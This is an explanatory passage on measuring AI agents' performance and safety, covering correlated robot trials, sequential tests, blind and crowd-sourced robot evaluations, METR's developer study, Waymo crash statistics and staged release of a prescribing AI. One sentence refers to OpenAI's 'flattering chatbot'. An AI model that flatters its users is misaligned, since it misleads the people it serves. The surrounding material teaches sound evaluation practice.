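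The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) had a robot try to pick up 25 unfamiliar objects ten times each, and reported a success rate of 83.2%, give or take 7.9 points. If all 250 results were independent, the 95% margin would be only 4.6 points. But a slippery object is likely to be hard to pick up every time. If results for the same object had a correlation of 0.2, the 250 attempts would give only as much information as about 89 attempts at different objects, and the margin would be about 7.8 points. Testers therefore learn more from trying new objects than from repeating old ones.

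Cui and colleagues also sent their policy to Hello Robot, UCLA and the research institute Ai2 for testing. The success rates on three other types of robot arm were 70% to 83%. This is good evidence that the policy works on other robots, but the tests were not fully independent because people from all three organisations co-wrote the paper.

### Stopping a trial early

Checking the results every few trials and stopping as soon as one policy looks significantly better makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another opportunity for one. Ten evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, raise the overall chance of a false alarm to about 19%. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that adding trials to an inconclusive test and running it again causes the same problem.

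A *sequential test* lets a tester check the results repeatedly without raising the chance of a false alarm above the chosen limit. In a simple version, the tester runs both policies from the same starting conditions and ignores every pair of runs in which both succeed or both fail. The tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new policy succeeds and by 0.5 whenever only the old one does. If the policies are equally good, the two results are equally likely, so the score stays the same on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test lasts, so the tester can stop at 20 and conclude that the new policy is better. If the new policy wins 80% of the remaining pairs, reaching 20 typically takes about 16 of them.

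Snyder and colleagues' method, *STEP*, usually needs fewer trials because the tester sets a maximum number in advance. STEP divides the permitted chance of a false alarm evenly among the trials. With a limit of 5% and a maximum of 500 trials per policy, each trial is allotted 0.01 percentage points. At each stage, a program works out which combinations of the policies' success counts are far enough apart to stop the test, while keeping the total chance of a false alarm within the limit.

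| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available per policy | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel, after less or more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
| Clean up a spill, with unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
| Put a carrot on a plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided |
| Put an aubergine in a basket, in simulation | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |

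The ranges in the first two rows depend on the maximum. Raising it from 50 to 500 increased the number of trials for the towel only from 19 to 23, so a high maximum adds few trials when the difference is large. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential tests, although on easy comparisons they all stopped after about the same number of trials.

No method could distinguish between the two carrot policies after 100 trials each. A conventional test would need about 490 trials per policy to have 80% power to detect such a difference, so the undecided result is unsurprising and does not show that the policies are equally good.

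Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the size of an improvement, because a test is more likely to stop during a lucky run. As with the optimizer's curse, the remedy is to estimate the success rate from new trials.

### Blind trials on real robots

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros et al., 2025) describes unusually careful tests at Toyota Research Institute of whether a robot learns a task better if it has first trained on hundreds of others. The researchers ran 1,800 real-world trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition.

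The person running each trial did not know which policy was controlling the robot, so they could not favour one by giving it more time or a more generous mark. For each starting arrangement, the tester ran every policy in a random order, so a change in the light was unlikely to favour any of them. The tester put the objects back in the same places with the help of an image of the intended arrangement laid over the live camera picture. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the runs and found that 2.31% of the success marks were in dispute.

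The testers also recorded milestones, such as whether the robot had grasped an apple. Success rates differed significantly between the two kinds of policy on two of five long tasks, while the share of milestones reached differed significantly on four. Partial credit can therefore make a small test more informative, but the milestones need to matter to the user. A robot that cores an apple and then drops it has made progress, but the user still has no apple to eat. The team's sequential test works only for success or failure, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops efficient comparisons for other kinds of score.

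Across all the tasks, robots that had trained on many other tasks before specialising did better than robots that had learned only one. Barreiros and colleagues found many of their effects only because they ran more trials than is usual in robotics, and they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. Their error margins do not account for chance in training. Retraining the same kind of policy from a different random start might produce a better or worse robot, and repeated trials of one trained policy cannot measure that difference.

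Careful trials in one laboratory also don't show how a robot will perform elsewhere. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads the testing across seven universities with the same type of robot. A central server picks two policies at random, and an evaluator runs both on a scene and instruction of their choice, without knowing which policy is which. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress, records a preference and explains it.

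To turn these preferences into a ranking, Atreya and colleagues start from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

Two policies with equal ability each have a 50% chance of winning, and a policy whose ability is 1 higher than its opponent's has a 73% chance. A program finds the abilities that best fit the recorded preferences. Atreya and colleagues add terms for task difficulty, because a task too hard for both policies gives little evidence of which is better.

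To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies after each of 612 comparisons, making 4,284 runs. The ranking from preferences matched the ranking from all these runs better than one from a conventional test with 44 runs per policy on a fixed set of 17 tasks. However, Atreya and colleagues based the full ranking on the same scenes and evaluators as the preferences, which gave RoboArena an advantage. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. When Jeon and colleagues reran RoboArena in their video simulator, agreement with the real ranking also improved as they added trials.

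RoboArena shows which policy is better over a wide range of tasks, but not whether the best one is good enough to use. Its varied scenes also make it hard to isolate the effect of a single change, such as a new camera angle, so a developer who wants to measure that effect needs controlled trials like Toyota's.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Users' impressions are a poor substitute for measuring the outcome. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%.

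If the programmers had not also done some tasks without AI, the researchers would have had only the programmers' favourable opinions to go on. The result applies to a small group of experts using the tools of early 2025, which were much weaker than today's.

METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools and more programmers, and reported the results in February 2026. Returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so METR decided to change the design of the experiment.

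Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without an agent can make the comparison fair, but only for the tasks that people agree to include. Once people rely on an agent, few want to work without it, so it becomes hard to measure how they would perform on their own. A company that wants to know what an agent contributes should therefore measure that baseline before everyone adopts the agent.

### Waymo's crash record

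Waymo's driverless taxis have one of the largest real-world records of any learned agent. In September 2026, the company reported that over 271 million miles they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Waymo also reported a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

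The figure for serious crashes depends on very few events. EVwire reports that in the previous update, which ran to March 2026, the reduction was 94%, or 45 fewer crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had about 48 serious crashes, and Waymo had about 3. With so few Waymo crashes, the true reduction could be from about 82% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments about blame. Finding a fair human baseline is harder, because self-driving companies have to report minor bumps that most drivers would never mention to the police. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, tried to correct for this. They read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged that a typical driver would have reported only 22% of them (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often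 than people*). Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles.

Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60% and 76%. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the results also varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

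Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical because crash data for self-driving cars are much harder to sort than data for human drivers. IIHS did have to use judgement, but the two rates would be equal only if its researchers had counted about 203 driverless Waymo crashes instead of 64. Different judgements could change the size of the reduction but are unlikely to account for all of it. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

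ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* objects that the average human driver's car may be very old and lack modern safety technology. Comparing Waymo with new cars that have driver assistance would be a stricter test of its driving. The right baseline depends on the decision. A city that wants to know how robotaxis would affect road safety needs to know which journeys they would replace, because some passengers might otherwise have taken a bus.

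IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers in the same areas and years, but nobody assigned journeys at random, so differences in routes or times of day could explain part of the result. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. A company with a worse record has less reason to publish its mileage.

The evidence about deaths is weaker. Waymo has almost reached the threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths. It is also based on the human death rate on all American roads, whereas Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, a fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take more than 40 years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo was driving in spring 2026.

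### Releasing an agent in stages

When a trial cannot be long enough to rule out serious harm, developers can limit how much harm the agent could do while they learn more. For example, in a pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. It can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin, which limits the damage from a bad choice.

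| Patients | What a physician does | Highest plausible rate of bad prescriptions if none appear by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a sample every week | Depends on the sample |

In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, a patient may already be using the treatment when the physician finds the mistake, but by then the first 100 cases should have exposed any common fault. The figures in the last column depend on physicians noticing every bad prescription, but a physician who has approved ninety good ones in a row may read the next less carefully. The organisers could test this by adding a few prescriptions with known faults.

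The weekly samples are mainly useful for finding problems that start later. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week, and a software update makes 2% of prescriptions bad. Each week's sample would have about a 33% chance of containing a bad one, so the physician would take about three weeks on average to see the first. If the AI were issuing 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 60 patients would have received a bad one by then. The sample size should therefore depend on how many bad prescriptions the organisers would accept before someone notices.

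Weekly monitoring can also raise false alarms. If the organisers test for a change every week at the 5% level and nothing changes, they have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests solve this problem too, because they control the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. The organisers should decide in advance which results would move the agent to the next stage and which would return it to an earlier one. Otherwise, they may excuse a bad result after seeing it.

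RoboArena uses a simpler form of staging. Before each new policy goes to other universities, a specially trained evaluator tries it in a few scenes, ready to intervene if it might damage the robot.

### Slow harms, rare events and drift

A physician's approval shows only that a prescription looked reasonable on the day, not whether the patient's skin improved or the treatment caused irritation a month later. To find out, the organisers have to contact patients again after the treatment has had time to work. OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering chatbot had the same weakness.

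Even a large pilot will usually miss a rare harm. If a treatment causes a severe reaction in one patient in 10,000, a pilot with 500 patients has about a 5% chance of including even one case. After release, doctors and patients therefore need an easy way to report problems, and someone has to compare the reports with the number of patients treated. Near misses can give an earlier warning. In a self-driving fleet, hard braking is far more common than fatal crashes, so a rise in hard braking would show up much sooner than a rise in deaths. But hard braking is a proxy for danger, and it would become useless as a warning if engineers tuned the cars to brake less.

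Trial results can also go out of date if customers, roads or diseases change, and the agent's own records may not show the change. After the general release, a company can keep a small, randomly chosen group without the agent. If sales fall equally in both groups, the cause is probably the market, but if they fall only where the agent works, the agent is the likelier cause. When the agent is helpful, members of the comparison group miss the benefit. That may be unacceptable for a medical treatment that clearly works, but a shop chain can usually accept having staff order the milk in one branch out of twenty.
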